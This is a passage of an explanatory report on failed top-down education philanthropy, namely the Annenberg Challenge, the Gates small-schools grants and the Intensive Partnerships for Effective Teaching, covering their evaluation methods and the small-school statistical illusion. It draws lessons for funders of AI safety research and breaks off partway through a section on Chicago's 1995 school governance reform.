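# Failed top-down education philanthropy and its lessons for funders who design research fields

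## Three programmes that tried to redesign American schools

Between 1993 and 2016, two American foundations paid for three large attempts to change how public schools work. In December 1993 the publisher Walter Annenberg pledged $500 million to what became the Annenberg Challenge, a set of 18 reform projects, most of them in big cities. In 2000 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began to fund small high schools, some new and some created by dividing large existing ones. In 2009 it began the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, which funded three school districts and four networks of charter schools (publicly funded schools that operate outside the ordinary district) to rate their teachers and act on the ratings.

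All three programmes fell short of what their founders had announced, and people who distrust ambitious donors still cite them. In *The New Philanthropists*, a mid-2000s article in Education Next, donors name the Annenberg Challenge as what they want to avoid. Inside Philanthropy's retrospective on the teacher programme is titled *It's One of the Biggest Failures Yet in K-12 Philanthropy* (K-12 means kindergarten to the last year of high school). This reputation is only partly deserved. Small schools in New York City helped their pupils, and local groups, rather than the foundation, chose how to spend most of the Annenberg money.

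### Who runs American schools, and who pays for them

The American constitution leaves education to the states, which delegate the daily running of schools to more than 13,000 local districts. An elected or appointed board governs each district and hires its chief administrator, the superintendent. States license teachers, set graduation requirements, choose the standardised tests and limit what districts may tax and spend, according to Brookings' *A primer on elementary and secondary education in the United States* (2023). Federal authority is weak, and the U.S. Department of Education may not control a school's curriculum, administration or personnel unless Congress has authorised it. Teachers' unions bargain over working conditions, and their contracts narrow what a principal can change. A foundation has no formal authority in this system. It can offer conditional grants to people who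 do, but they may leave or change their minds before the money runs out.

School funding is also public. *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education* (Moore and Nelson, 2026) reports that schools took in $1.04 trillion in 2023–24, 88.3 percent of it from state and local governments. Revenue was smaller when the Gates Foundation committed its first $350 million to small schools, but that commitment was still less than a tenth of one percent of the $419.5 billion that schools received in 2001–02 (Congressional Research Service, *Funding for Public Elementary and Secondary Schools*, 2026). When Jay Greene tried in 2005 to count all private giving to public schools, he arrived at about one-third of 1 percent of school spending. In Education Next's *When Foundations Focus on Top-Down Reform*, he recalls likening the effort to pouring buckets of water into the sea.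 The Annenberg Challenge (2002) acknowledged in its closing report that its $1.1 billion, including matching money, would not have bought one $25 textbook for each of the country's 47 million public school pupils. In Chicago, a typical grant was $39,000 to an elementary school with a yearly budget of $3.8 million.

### How a funder expects a grant to work

A funder's **theory of change** is its belief about how, step by step, a grant will lead to a result too large for the grant to pay for directly. *High Time For High School Reform* (2003), by the American Institutes for Research and SRI International, describes the theory behind the small schools roughly as follows. The foundation pays organisations that help to create small high schools in many places, those schools succeed, their success leads to large-scale reform, and families everywhere end up with a choice of schools. Public money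 had to take over at some point. Tom Vander Ark, who ran the foundation's education work, told Education Next that this was a $10 billion to $20 billion problem and that the foundation might over time contribute a tenth of the solutions.

*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the teacher programme's longer chain of steps. The programme would measure how effective each teacher was and use the measure to decide whom to hire, keep, train and promote. Teaching would then improve, pupils from poor and minority families would get more of the good teaching, and their results would rise sharply. Any step could fail, and to an outsider, a failure to use the measure in those decisions would look much like a failure of better teaching to raise results, because test scores would stay the same in both cases.

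In **active grantmaking**, the funder chooses the problem and the approach, then finds or develops people to carry it out. In **responsive grantmaking**, the funder chooses among ideas that applicants bring. Education Next's article makes a similar distinction between older foundations, which tended to let grantees set their own goals, and newer donors, who set goals themselves and personally oversaw the grants. Most programmes mix the two approaches. For example, the Annenberg Foundation did not at first invite the San Francisco Bay area to apply, because none of the area's districts ranked among the country's largest. Local educators raised $25 million from William Hewlett and the Hewlett Foundation anyway and proposed to find another $50 million, and the Annenberg Foundation signed on as a cosponsor.

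Foundations often work through an **intermediary**, an organisation that receives a foundation's money and passes it, or help, on to schools or researchers, because their own staffs are too small to deal with thousands of principals. The Annenberg Foundation made using an intermediary a condition of its grants, partly to involve business and university leaders who had stayed out of school reform. The projects also kept their distance from the districts so that the money would not be absorbed into ordinary school budgets. By the mid-2000s the Gates Foundation was working with more than a hundred intermediaries in two hundred cities. This arrangement puts another organisation, with its own plans, between the funder and the classroom.

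Some funders of AI safety research work in a similar way, so they have reason to study these cases. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through faults, aims their makers did not intend, or misuse. A funder that publishes a request for proposals, a public call for applications on topics it has named, has chosen the problem and sometimes part of the approach before any researcher applies. Like the school funders, it relies on a theory of change, in this case that researchers will answer its questions and that the people who build AI systems will use the answers. Research grants seldom produce outcomes as easy to count as a graduation rate, so it is easier to see where a funder's plan went wrong in the school programmes.

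### The programmes side by side

The small schools grants paid for **start-up schools**, small schools created from scratch, and **conversion schools**, made by dividing existing large schools. By about 2005 the grants had supported some 820 new schools and the division of about 750 old ones. The table's dollar figures for the teacher programme come from *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a brief that replaced an earlier version. A 2018 Inside Philanthropy article gives $575 million in all and $212 million from the foundation.

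| | Annenberg Challenge | Gates small schools grants | Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Gift in December 1993, first grants in 1994, most projects over by 2002 | From 2000, through most of the decade | 2009 to 2016 |
| Money | $500 million from the foundation, over $600 million in matching money | $350 million committed in 2000; over $1.2 billion between 2002 and about 2005 | $597 million, of which $237 million came from the foundation |
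| Who designed what | Foundation: shared beliefs and conditions. Local groups: the strategy | Foundation: small size and the two routes to it. Intermediaries and schools: much of the rest | Foundation: the overall plan. Sites: their own rating systems and policies within it |
| Who carried it out | Intermediaries at 18 sites, with about 2,400 schools | Intermediaries, districts and schools | Three school districts and four charter networks |
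| Stated goal | Better inner-city and rural schools, and arts in every child's education | A national graduation rate of at least 80 percent, up from about 65, with graduates ready for college | More effective teaching and, through it, higher achievement, graduation and college attendance, above all for low-income minority pupils |
| Main evaluator | A separate evaluator for each site | American Institutes for Research and SRI International; MDRC in New York | RAND and American Institutes for Research |
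| Result in a line | More training for teachers, no transformation of city school systems | Strong results in New York, limited effect overall | New teacher ratings, little change for pupils |
| Source | Annenberg Challenge | American Institutes for Research and SRI International; Education Next | Stecher and colleagues |

The programmes also form a sequence. One of the Annenberg Challenge's core beliefs was that children learn more in small schools where teachers know them well, and in November 1994 a $25 million grant went to four New York groups that were already trying to create such schools. The Gates Foundation took up the same idea six years later. In a speech to city school leaders, *Council of the Great City Schools* (2017), Bill Gates said the foundation had found closing and replacing schools too expensive and too difficult politically, and had come to think that teachers, relationships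 and high expectations explained the best schools, whatever their size. In 2007 it started Measures of Effective Teaching, a research project on how to judge teaching fairly, and two years later the Partnerships. In 2017 he announced that the foundation would stop investing directly in new initiatives based on teacher ratings and would support about 30 networks of schools, each free to choose its own approach, which was close to how Annenberg had started.

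### What "top-down" means here

The three programmes were top-down to different degrees. A funder can prescribe the goal, the method, the measure of success or the partners who do the work, and it can prescribe any one of these without the others.

The Annenberg Foundation prescribed a broad goal and a kind of partner but let local groups choose their methods. The groups had to embrace eight beliefs about good schools, match each grant dollar with one or two of their own, and work through an intermediary. The foundation also set no common standard for judging results. Evaluators reported site by site, and in many cities people resisted using test scores as one measure of the grants.

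In its small schools programme, the Gates Foundation also prescribed part of the method. New schools were to have no more than 400 pupils, and large schools were to split into smaller ones. The foundation also wanted close relationships and demanding, inquiry-based lessons, though a funder can check a school's size far more easily than the quality of its lessons.

In the Partnerships, the foundation prescribed something in all four categories. It chose the evaluators, and it chose the seven sites after what RAND's *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2016) describes as careful screening. It required each site to base its ratings partly on classroom observation and growth in pupils' achievement, and to use them in decisions about hiring, training, pay and dismissal. But the sites built the rating systems and set the thresholds, and under those thresholds almost every teacher was rated effective.

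Greene instead calls a reform top-down when a central authority, such as a mayor, a state or the federal government, imposes it on schools, and bottom-up when it gives parents choices that they will later fight to keep. By that definition, a foundation could design every detail of a small school and still be doing bottom-up work, as long as families chose to attend it. Greene's distinction concerns whether a reform will outlive its political sponsors, while the question of what a funder prescribes concerns whether the plan was any good and who could correct it.

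### How evaluators compare schools

Two units recur in the evidence. A **percentage point** is the difference between two percentages. A graduation rate that goes from 60 to 70 percent has risen by 10 percentage points, or about 17 percent. A **standard deviation** measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with a bell-shaped spread, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. Researchers divide a gain by the standard deviation to compare tests marked on different scales. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would lift a pupil from the middle of the group to above about 54 percent of the others.

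Gates said in 2017 that graduation rates in New York's small schools were more than 30 percentage points higher than in the schools they replaced. This comparison does not establish whether the new schools were better or attracted pupils who were more likely to graduate anywhere.

A **lottery comparison** estimates a school's effect by comparing applicants who won a place in a random draw with those who lost. Suppose 300 pupils apply for 100 places and the school draws lots. Winners and losers are then alike, on average, in ambition, family and earlier marks. Researchers follow everyone who entered the draw, wherever they go to school afterwards. If 75 percent of the winners and 66 percent of the losers graduate, the estimated effect of winning a place is 9 percentage points. Some winners go elsewhere and some losers get into a similar school by another route, so the effect of attending is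 normally larger than this gap, and researchers scale the gap up to allow for this. MDRC, a research organisation, used this method to study New York's small high schools. The method is limited because it covers only pupils who applied to schools popular enough to need a draw, and it compares those schools only with the ones the losers attended instead.

Foundations don't choose whole districts at random, so evaluators often use **difference-in-differences**, which compares the change over time in funded places with the change in similar unfunded places. If graduation rises from 60 to 70 percent in a funded district and from 62 to 69 percent in comparable districts, the estimated effect is 10 minus 7, or 3 percentage points. New Classrooms' *Final Impact Results* (2019), on a different school programme, has a typical design, with seven years of test scores from before the programme and three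 from during it, for participating schools and similar schools in the same city. RAND applied the method to whole schools in *The Impact on Students of the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching*.

The comparison is valid only if, without the grant, outcomes in both groups would have changed at the same rate. If a district was already improving faster than the comparison schools when the foundation chose it, the grant will look more effective than it was. The comparison understates the effect if the comparison schools receive some of the same treatment, as happened with the Partnerships. Three of the four states involved introduced their own teacher evaluations with consequences during those years, so the estimates of Stecher and colleagues measure what the programme added to state policy, which is less than the effect that rating teachers might have where no one had tried it.

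## Finding the cause: why small schools looked like the answer

In April 2000, the Gates Foundation pledged $350 million over three years for better teaching and wider access to technology, Education Week (2001) reported. Its early grants went to promising reforms at every level of schooling. According to American Institutes for Research and SRI International, the foundation's staff then became convinced that high schools worked worse than any other part of American education and that few other funders were trying to fix them. They narrowed their focus and chose small high schools as the remedy.

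### Large schools as the problem

They wanted to replace the comprehensive high school, which takes in all of a community's teenagers, often more than a thousand, and offers separate academic and vocational programmes. Vander Ark (2001), in *2001 House Appropriations Committee*, told members of Congress that pupils were going through high school with little adult contact. The following year, in ASCD's *The Case for Small High Schools* (2002), he gave size as one of the main reasons high schools were struggling. In the large schools the evaluators visited, some teachers saw 160 pupils a day and found it hard to get to know any of them. A pupil whom no adult knows can stop working or attending before anyone steps in.

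The foundation wanted schools with about 100 pupils in each grade and ten other attributes. Seven concerned the school as a whole: personal attention, a climate of respect and responsibility, high expectations, promotion for mastering the work rather than for time spent in class, technology as a tool, a common focus, and time for teachers to work together. The other three concerned lessons, in which pupils were to investigate questions, study them in depth and show what they had learned by using it. The foundation later shortened the list to "rigor, relevance and relationships".

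Small schools were supposed to let adults and children know one another, which would make good teaching possible but not guarantee it. "It is not just about size," Jim Shelton, the foundation's programme director for education, said in Rethinking Schools' *The Gates Foundation and Small Schools*.

The evaluators wrote down three assumptions behind this diagnosis: that small, personal high schools lead to better and fairer results, that outside money and people can create such schools or turn existing schools into them, and that the reform can spread widely enough to change what families demand. Each assumption needed its own evidence. A researcher could prove that pupils do better in small schools and still not know whether a foundation can create one by splitting a large school into four.

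The foundation bypassed districts and state education departments and paid intermediaries to create the schools. It made the first 12 of these grants between August 2000 and April 2001, each for between four and 60 schools. Some grantees had a design to copy. The High Tech High Foundation planned nine charter schools modelled on its San Diego school, and EdVisions wanted to reproduce a Minnesota school run by a teachers' cooperative. Others had principles but no design. The Model Secondary Schools Project, working in eight cities, left each planning team to invent its own school, and New Visions for Public Schools in New York invited community groups and schools to apply together. Many intermediaries had limited influence because they were often one of several organisations giving a school money and advice.

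### What the programme cost

Published totals for the small schools grants run from a few hundred million dollars to nearly $2 billion. They differ mostly because people counted at different times and included different grants. Education Week reported in November 2001 that the foundation had put $277 million into creating small schools and dividing large ones. Rethinking Schools counted almost $1 billion in school grants over four years, including about $735 million for high school reform. The statistician Howard Wainer put the foundation's spending at $1.7 billion by 2001, but that covered all its grants to education projects, so critics who apply the figure to small schools overstate the early spending about sixfold.

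The best figure for the investment is over $1.5 billion by 2006, from the evaluators' report *Contrasting Paths to Small-School Reform* (Shear, Means and colleagues, 2008). Education Week and Rethinking Schools give lower figures, at least partly because they cover shorter periods. By mid-2006 the foundation was supporting more than 1,600 high schools (Education Week, 2006), so it had spent a little over $900,000 per school on average, including whatever the intermediaries kept for their own work.

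### Why small schools crowd both ends of a ranking

In December 2006 Wainer and Harris Zwerling published an article in the education magazine *Phi Delta Kappan* arguing that people who admired small schools had been misled by a statistical illusion. Marshall Memo (2006), a weekly digest for school leaders, summarised their argument, and *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) restated it with the mathematics.

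The equation in his title gives the **standard error** of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to stray by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ and the average covers n people, the standard error is σ/√n, so averages vary more for small groups than for large ones. Wainer first illustrates this with a map of kidney cancer rates in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural, but so are the counties with the highest rates, many of them next door, so clean air and fresh food are unlikely to explain the low rates. In a county of 100 people, one death is enough to move the county from among the lowest rates to among the highest.

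The same thing happens to schools. Imagine a state where every school is equally good and chance determines which one each pupil attends. Pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1. A small school tests 100 pupils, so its average score has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1. A large school tests 900, so its standard error is 1/√900, or about 0.033.

A gap of 0.1 is one standard error for a small school's average and three for a large school's. By luck alone, about 16 percent of small schools will average more than 0.1 above the state, but only about 0.1 percent of large schools will. If the state has 500 schools of each size, about 80 schools will clear the mark, and all but one or so of them will be small. A visitor who studied only those 80 would conclude that small schools were better, even though all the schools in this example are equally good. About 80 schools will also fall more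 than 0.1 below the state average, and nearly all of those will be small too.

Real schools differ in their teaching and above all in their pupils' backgrounds, and these differences do not fade as a school grows. The pattern is therefore weaker in real data, but Wainer and Zwerling found it. Among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade scores, the smallest 3 percent accounted for six of the top 50, four times their share, and nine of the bottom 50. Across all the schools, average scores were about the same whatever the enrolment.

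Chance also moves a school's scores from one year to the next. *Random Variation in Student Performance by Class Size* (Goetz, 2005) studied changes in Pennsylvania scores and warned that, in small schools, chance differences between one year's pupils and the next could move results in ways that teachers could not control. Averaging several years reduces this effect. In the example, three years of 100 pupils make 300, which lowers the standard error from 0.1 to about 0.058.

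### Did the foundation make this mistake?

Wainer thought so, and wrote that funders had spent more than a billion dollars on a theory that came from ignorance of the equation. The story is now popular with people who teach statistics. Washington Monthly's *Why the Best Performing Schools Are Small Schools* (2013) repeats it as fact and describes the Gates Foundation as one of many charities that looked only at the top of the rankings.

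Wainer supports this part of his case with Pennsylvania test scores and does not cite a foundation document. His high school data also fit the story badly, because eleventh graders at larger schools had higher average scores. Wainer reports that small high schools were still over-represented among both the highest and lowest scorers, but the Marshall Memo's summary of the earlier article says they were scarce among the high scorers. If that summary is right, a funder looking at a list of Pennsylvania's best high schools would have preferred large ones.

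American Institutes for Research and SRI International, drawing on the foundation's papers and interviews with its staff, traced the idea to school visits instead. In 1999 and 2000 foundation officials toured high schools that reformers admired, and four of these became the models for early grants: High Tech High, the Met in Providence, Minnesota New Country School and New Technology High School in California. A later position paper cited research on teaching and school climate. Nothing in this account depends on a ranking of schools by test score, so the charge that the foundation relied on one is unproven.

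Visits to admired schools have a weakness similar to that of a ranking. The officials saw small schools that had succeeded, or were thought to have, but didn't tour comparable small schools that had failed. The models were also young and unusual. High Tech High opened in September 2000, five months after the foundation made its pledge. New Country had 124 pupils in six grades in a country town. At New Technology High, 4 percent of pupils were poor enough to qualify for subsidised lunches, although the programme's main concern was poor children in cities. Only the Met, at 74 percent, was similar in that respect to the schools the foundation hoped to create. The evaluators were right to call the four schools "existence proofs", because they showed that a good small high school could exist, but they gave no indication of how many attempts would produce a bad one.

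Research on school size gave a more cautious answer than the visits did. In a review cited by the American Federation of Teachers, Kathleen Cotton counted 23 studies of achievement in small schools; nine found an improvement and 14 found no effect. The University of Michigan's *High schools with 600-900 students are "ideal" size for learning* describes a study in which Valerie Lee and Julia Smith followed nearly 10,000 pupils in 789 high schools. They agreed that most high schools were too large, but they recommended 600 to 900 students, well above the foundation's limit of 400. In *Small Schools*, Howley concluded from his review that small schools could matter especially to disadvantaged children, but he warned that the evidence did not extend to schools within schools, which is roughly what a conversion creates.

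Most of the case for small schools also rested on correlations that did not account for differences in who attends them, as the abstract of *Assessing the Effects of Small School Size on Mathematics Achievement* (2008) points out. Together, the studies gave a funder good reason to try new small schools for poor pupils, but little reason to settle on a size of 400 pupils and even less to divide hundreds of existing schools.

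### What the evaluators measured

The foundation hired the two research organisations in March 2001, and they followed its schools for five years, eventually collecting data from more than 100 schools under 22 intermediaries. They surveyed teachers, pupils and school leaders, interviewed staff, watched lessons, and obtained attendance and test records from districts.

They also collected schoolwork, which few evaluators do. They gathered the assignments teachers set in tenth-grade English and mathematics classes and the work pupils handed in. Experienced teachers from other schools scored the assignments for rigour (whether pupils had to work out ideas for themselves or only repeat what they had read) and for relevance to life outside school. They then scored the pupils' work for understanding, reasoning and clear expression. The team compared 1,108 pieces of work from 624 pupils at 12 start-up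 schools with 577 pieces from 301 pupils at eight nearby comprehensive schools. The foundation's theory concerned inquiry and depth, some of which a standard test would have missed.

The table shows the results that Shear and colleagues reported for start-up and conversion schools. They compared start-up schools with large high schools. They mostly compared conversion schools with the same schools about two years earlier, before they were divided, but used other schools in the district for test scores, attendance and promotion.

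| | Start-up schools | Conversion schools |
|---|---|---|
| School culture, from surveys | Higher on every measure in the first year | Higher on three of six measures; overall index unchanged |
| Rigour of assignments | Same in English, somewhat higher in mathematics | Unchanged |
| Relevance of assignments | Higher in both subjects | Higher in both subjects |
| Quality of English work | 44 percent moderate or better, against 29 percent | Better than before |
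| Quality of mathematics work | Under 20 percent moderate or better, as in the large schools | Worse than before |
| Pupils' interest in schoolwork | Higher | Lower than before |
| Attendance | Higher in three of four districts | No difference in three districts |
| Promotion from ninth to tenth grade | Higher in both districts with data | No difference in two districts |
| Test scores | Higher in one of four districts, same in three | No difference in three districts |

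In English, pupils in the start-up schools did better work than pupils in the comparison schools, though their teachers had set assignments of about the same difficulty. The foundation would have expected this, because pupils who feel that an adult is watching their progress may try harder at the same task. The difference remained after the evaluators adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and their classes' earlier achievement. But the pupils or their parents had chosen these schools, and an adjustment for past scores does not capture everything that leads a family to choose. The interviews do suggest a real effect, at least on attendance. One father said there was "no place to hide", and teachers telephoned home when a pupil was missing.

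Mathematics was disappointing in both kinds of school. New schools struggled to find certified mathematics teachers who could teach through projects, and many pupils arrived without the basic skills the projects required.

The start-up schools had other problems that might have eroded their gains. American schools receive funding per pupil, and a school of 400 brings in too little to pay for much administration, so teachers took on budgets and counselling. In each of the first four years, they also wrote the curriculum for a new grade. At many schools, the culture weakened in the second year, when newcomers joined the founders. As the grants ran down, a few schools increased class sizes, which threatened the close relationships that were the reason for being small. Most of the schools had not yet graduated a class, so the evaluators could not measure progress towards the foundation's goal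 for graduation rates.

### Why dividing large schools was harder

Dividing a large school seemed quicker than opening new ones. The buildings, staff and pupils were already there, and one grant could reach well over a thousand teenagers, whereas a start-up school typically opened with between 60 and 100. But people who convert a school have to work with its existing staff, families and ways of teaching, while people who design a start-up can decide how it should teach and then recruit teachers and families who like the idea.

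Wainer, drawing on a 2005 article in the *Seattle Weekly*, describes one consequence at Mountlake Terrace High School, in the Seattle suburbs. The school used a Gates grant of almost a million dollars to divide its 1,800 pupils among five smaller schools. Class sizes stayed the same, but each new school had fewer teachers. Pupils complained that there was only one English teacher and one mathematics teacher, and that people ended up teaching subjects they did not really know. Wainer admits this is an anecdote, but arithmetic supports it. Suppose 30 of the 1,800 pupils want to take calculus. In one large school they fill a class. Spread evenly over five schools, they make five groups of six, and no school can spare a teacher for six pupils. Each school then has to drop the course, ask someone without the right background to teach it, or send its pupils to another of the five, which undoes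 the separation.

Shear and colleagues found the same pressures across their sample. Some schools had too few qualified teachers to staff every subject in each unit, so teachers and pupils crossed between units. Pupils and parents saw honours classes, arts courses and other electives disappear, and in some places they turned against the reform. Letting teachers and pupils choose their unit tended to make the units unequal, but the alternative was to assign them. At a school the evaluators call Logan, most of the teachers in the International Baccalaureate, a demanding college-preparatory programme, asked for the same unit, and the strongest pupils went with them. At another school, the coaches and athletes gathered in one unit.

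Practical questions used up staff time, such as who got which floor, who got the science laboratories, and when each unit could use the gymnasium. Most schools reported some relief only in the second or third year. Planning teams had often begun with vague ideas about what the new units would teach, and they put off curriculum until the structure was in place. The foundation's theory was that small size would make better teaching possible, but for several years reorganizing the schools displaced work on teaching. Mathematics suffered most, with more teacher turnover, more beginning teachers and more long-term substitutes than English.

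Most teachers had not asked for their schools to be converted. The decision usually came from the district, and although some teachers sat on planning teams, many felt shut out, and some expected the reform to pass like earlier ones. Those who did the planning mostly did it on top of a full-time job. District rules and systems also made their work harder. Some districts insisted on a single head for the whole building, or hired and budgeted for it as one school, and some had record systems that did not show which unit a pupil belonged to. One converted school in the study became a large school again when its district withdrew support, ostensibly because results had not improved.

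Shear and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the conversion results. The evaluators may have measured too early, since school reforms often take more than three years to affect pupils' results, and other researchers had found gains three and five years after a school was divided. Or the method may have been too weak, since moving people into smaller groups did not bring the expected changes in teaching. The data fit both explanations. But by the second year pupils were less interested in their schoolwork and their mathematics had got worse, so a funder who believed the first explanation would have had to account for the harm the reform was doing in the meantime.

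In 2006 the foundation's spokeswoman told Education Week that the new schools had "really great results" while existing schools improved more slowly. New York's results support her claim about new schools. The city replaced about 20 failing high schools with 200 small ones and let their principals hire their own staff, according to The Hechinger Report's *Small Schools Are Still Beautiful*. Education Week's *Small Schools* (2016) notes that MDRC later found higher graduation rates at the small schools, after the foundation had moved on.

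### What a cheap early test would have looked like

The foundation learned most of this after it had spent the money. It hired evaluators 11 months after it made its pledge, and by the time they first surveyed schools, in the spring of 2002, it had given out more than $277 million. The evaluators' 2003 report contained good advice that would have been more useful in 2000. They recommended that intermediaries start with just a few schools and refine the model before taking on more, and that some intermediaries get a one-year planning grant.

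A first test would have cost almost nothing, because states already held test scores for thousands of schools. An analyst could have plotted test scores against enrolment for every high school in several states, averaging several years of scores and adjusting for what pupils knew when they arrived. The plot would have shown the weak small schools along with the strong ones.

A better use of old records is to look for schools whose size changed for reasons unrelated to their quality. When a school closes, for example, the schools around it grow. *Using shocks to school enrollment to estimate the effect of school size* (2006) applied this method to openings, closings and mergers and found that smaller schools raised both mathematics scores and attendance. The same year, Barbara Schneider of Michigan State University and two colleagues estimated that urban and minority pupils in large schools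 would have gained no significant advantage from smaller ones. Old records would thus have left the foundation with a plausible idea and conflicting evidence, which is a good reason to pay for a small trial.

For start-up schools, the trial could have compared pupils who won an admission lottery with those who lost. The formula that explains the illusion also gives the size of trial needed. Suppose ten new schools each admit 100 pupils by lot, and researchers follow those 1,000 winners and 1,000 applicants who lost. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the two groups' averages has a standard error of √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. A true gain of 0.1 would be a little more than twice that, just enough to distinguish from chance. With a single school, 100 winners and 100 losers would give a standard error of 0.14, too large to detect the same gain. At the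 programme's average cost per school, ten schools would have cost about $9 million, less than 1 percent of what the foundation eventually spent. Researchers could have had attendance figures after a year and test scores after two.

Many start-up schools had trouble filling their first class, and a school with empty places has no lottery losers to study. But knowing about the shortage of applicants would have been useful in 2001. The foundation's theory of change supposed that good small schools would create demand for more of them, and the shortage would have been early evidence against it.

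Conversions needed a different trial, because dividing a large school affects everyone in the building. The foundation could have found 20 large schools willing to divide, then randomly chosen ten to fund at once and ten to fund two years later. With only 20 schools, the trial would have detected only large effects, however many pupils the schools had. Even so, the pattern that the evaluators eventually reported, with pupils less interested and doing worse in mathematics, could have emerged by about 2003, before the foundation had paid for hundreds of conversions.

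A third group of ten schools would have tested the diagnosis. These schools would have stayed large but given every pupil an adviser who met the same small group for four years. The foundation blamed anonymity, and size was one possible cause of it. If pupils with advisers had done as well as pupils in the divided schools, the foundation could have dealt with anonymity directly and kept the science laboratories, the calculus class and the football team in place.

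## Deciding how much to prescribe: the Annenberg Challenge

A funder who is unsure of the remedy can let local people choose it. Walter Annenberg did this in 1993, six years before the Gates Foundation chose small high schools. He avoided the risk of paying for one wrong idea in hundreds of schools, but evaluators in Chicago and Los Angeles could not show that his money had raised pupils' achievement.

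### The gift and its conditions

President Clinton hosted the announcement at the White House. Annenberg, who was 85, said that letting public education fail would "destroy our way of life in the United States" and asked other donors to join him. According to the closing report of the Annenberg Challenge, $57 million of his $500 million went to New American Schools, which developed models for restructuring schools, and $6 million went to the Education Commission of the States to spread those models. Another $50 million went to the Annenberg Institute for School Reform at Brown University, which left $387 million for local projects.

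Annenberg left it to Vartan Gregorian, then president of Brown, to distribute the money, and set no targets for test scores. Gregorian recruited university presidents and business leaders, who put together teams in their own cities to apply. The foundation's rules were mostly about partners and money. Each site had to use an intermediary, find matching funds, and spend 90 percent of its grant in ways that reached schools and classrooms. Sites also had to accept eight beliefs, two of which favoured small schools and networks of schools, but each site could decide what to do about those two. The rules did not cover how to teach reading or train teachers.

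Each site also had to decide how many schools to help, and most chose many. Boston and Chicago worked with about half their cities' schools, Los Angeles worked across 14 districts, and Philadelphia tried to reach every school at once. Site staff worried that they were missing the most troubled schools, which might be too disorganised to apply or to know what to ask for.

### What the matching money added

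Each site had to raise money from others before it could draw on its grant. *Can Philanthropy Fix Our Schools?* (Domanico, Innerst and colleagues, 2000), a critical study commissioned by the Thomas B. Fordham Foundation, gives the terms for the nine big-city projects. Los Angeles had to raise one dollar for each Annenberg dollar, the San Francisco Bay area three dollars, and the other seven projects two dollars. No more than half of the match could be public money.

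Funders set matching requirements to bring in more money and to find out whether anyone else thinks the project is worth paying for. A match does neither if a site can count money that donors would have spent anyway. Suppose a foundation gives $1 and requires $2 from others. If all of the $2 is new, the foundation has tripled the money for the project. If other donors had already committed $1.80 of it to similar work, the foundation's dollar has brought in only 20 cents of new money.

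Chicago had to match the Annenberg Foundation's $49.2 million with $98.4 million, half of it private and half public. *The Chicago Annenberg Challenge* (Shipps, Sconzert and Swyers, 1999) explains that the foundation agreed from the start to let the city count existing commitments. Chicago's foundations were already spending more than $12 million a year on school reform, or more than $60 million over five years, which exceeded the private half. The public half could come from money that the state already gave schools for poor pupils, about $300 million a year according to The Chicago Reporter. The city could therefore have met the condition without any new spending.

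By the end of 1999 the Chicago project had certified about $110 million in matching funds, but less than $5 million of this went to or through the project. The rest paid for other programmes with similar aims. The $150 million figure given for the Chicago project adds the match to the grant, but only the $49.2 million grant was certainly new money. The national total of $1.1 billion may also include matching funds that were not new, although some sites, such as the Bay Area, did raise new money.

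The match had another effect, which was to give Chicago's foundations a say in who won.

### Who decided in Chicago

In 1988 the Illinois legislature had given each of Chicago's roughly 550 schools its own elected council of six parents, two community members and two teachers. The councils could hire and fire principals and approve budgets. By 1994 about 38 percent of them had replaced their principal, but fewer people were running or voting in each election, and gains in achievement were hard to document.

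Three supporters of the 1988 law wanted to use Annenberg money to revive it: Anne Hallett, who ran a national campaign for urban school reform; William Ayers, a professor of education; and Warren Chapman, an education officer at the Joyce Foundation. Hallett and Chapman already advised the national programme informally, so they helped shape both its rules and Chicago's application. The three gathered a working group of 73 people, more than half of them from community groups and national reform organisations.

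The Annenberg Foundation had left the decision to Chicago, but four groups there competed to make it. The school system's central office, city hall and the teachers' union each submitted a proposal to rival the working group's. The presidents of three local foundations, Spencer, MacArthur and Joyce, promised in advance to match the working group's proposal and declined to do the same for the others. They also used their contacts to win over the mayor and the union. In January 1995 the working group's plan won $49.2 million over five years.

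The winning plan listed three problems for schools to work on: too little time for teachers to plan and learn, schools and classes that were too large, and the isolation of teachers and schools from one another and from their neighbourhoods. It did not prescribe a solution. Schools had to apply for grants in networks of at least three, with an outside partner such as a university or a community group. The founders expected schools to support one another and partners to bring ideas and train leaders. They also wanted to keep the money away from the central office, which many schools regarded as an obstacle to the 1988 law.

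The plan was for no more than ten highly visible sites, but the project funded 35 networks in the first round, 13 to carry out plans and 22 to make them. It had received 177 letters of intent and 77 full proposals. Most of the committee that wrote the request for proposals and screened the letters came from the working group, and some of its members led organisations that won grants. The project hired its executive director, Ken Rolling, barely in time for the first selection, yet these early choices had a lasting effect on spending. Shipps and colleagues calculate that the networks funded in 1995 had received 65 percent of all the money by 1997.

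Rolling had expected principals to come forward with ideas. He told The Chicago Reporter that they "didn't get it" because they were used to following instructions. Instead, outside organisations that knew how to write grant proposals came forward with their own programmes and then recruited schools. Some partnerships spent up to 18 months working out what to do together, and ten networks failed.

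Many of the partners were also new to the work. Sconzert, Smylie and Wenzel (2004), in *Working for School Improvement*, found that a third of the 45 partners funded in 1999 had never worked with schools on a long-term improvement project. The 45 included the Chicago Symphony Orchestra, a children's museum and a botanical conservatory's support group, as well as universities with years of experience in the same schools. Cultural institutions had the most to learn. Community groups that had specialised in involving parents were now trying to improve teaching, which they knew little about. The plan required each network to have a partner, but not one that knew how to improve a school.

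### A second reform from city hall

In June 1995, before the first grants went out, the Illinois legislature changed the law again, keeping the school councils but giving the mayor control of the system through a chief executive and a small board he appointed. The new managers put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils scored at or above the national norm on a standardised test, the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills. A school that did not improve while on probation could face reconstitution. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a set score to move up a grade.

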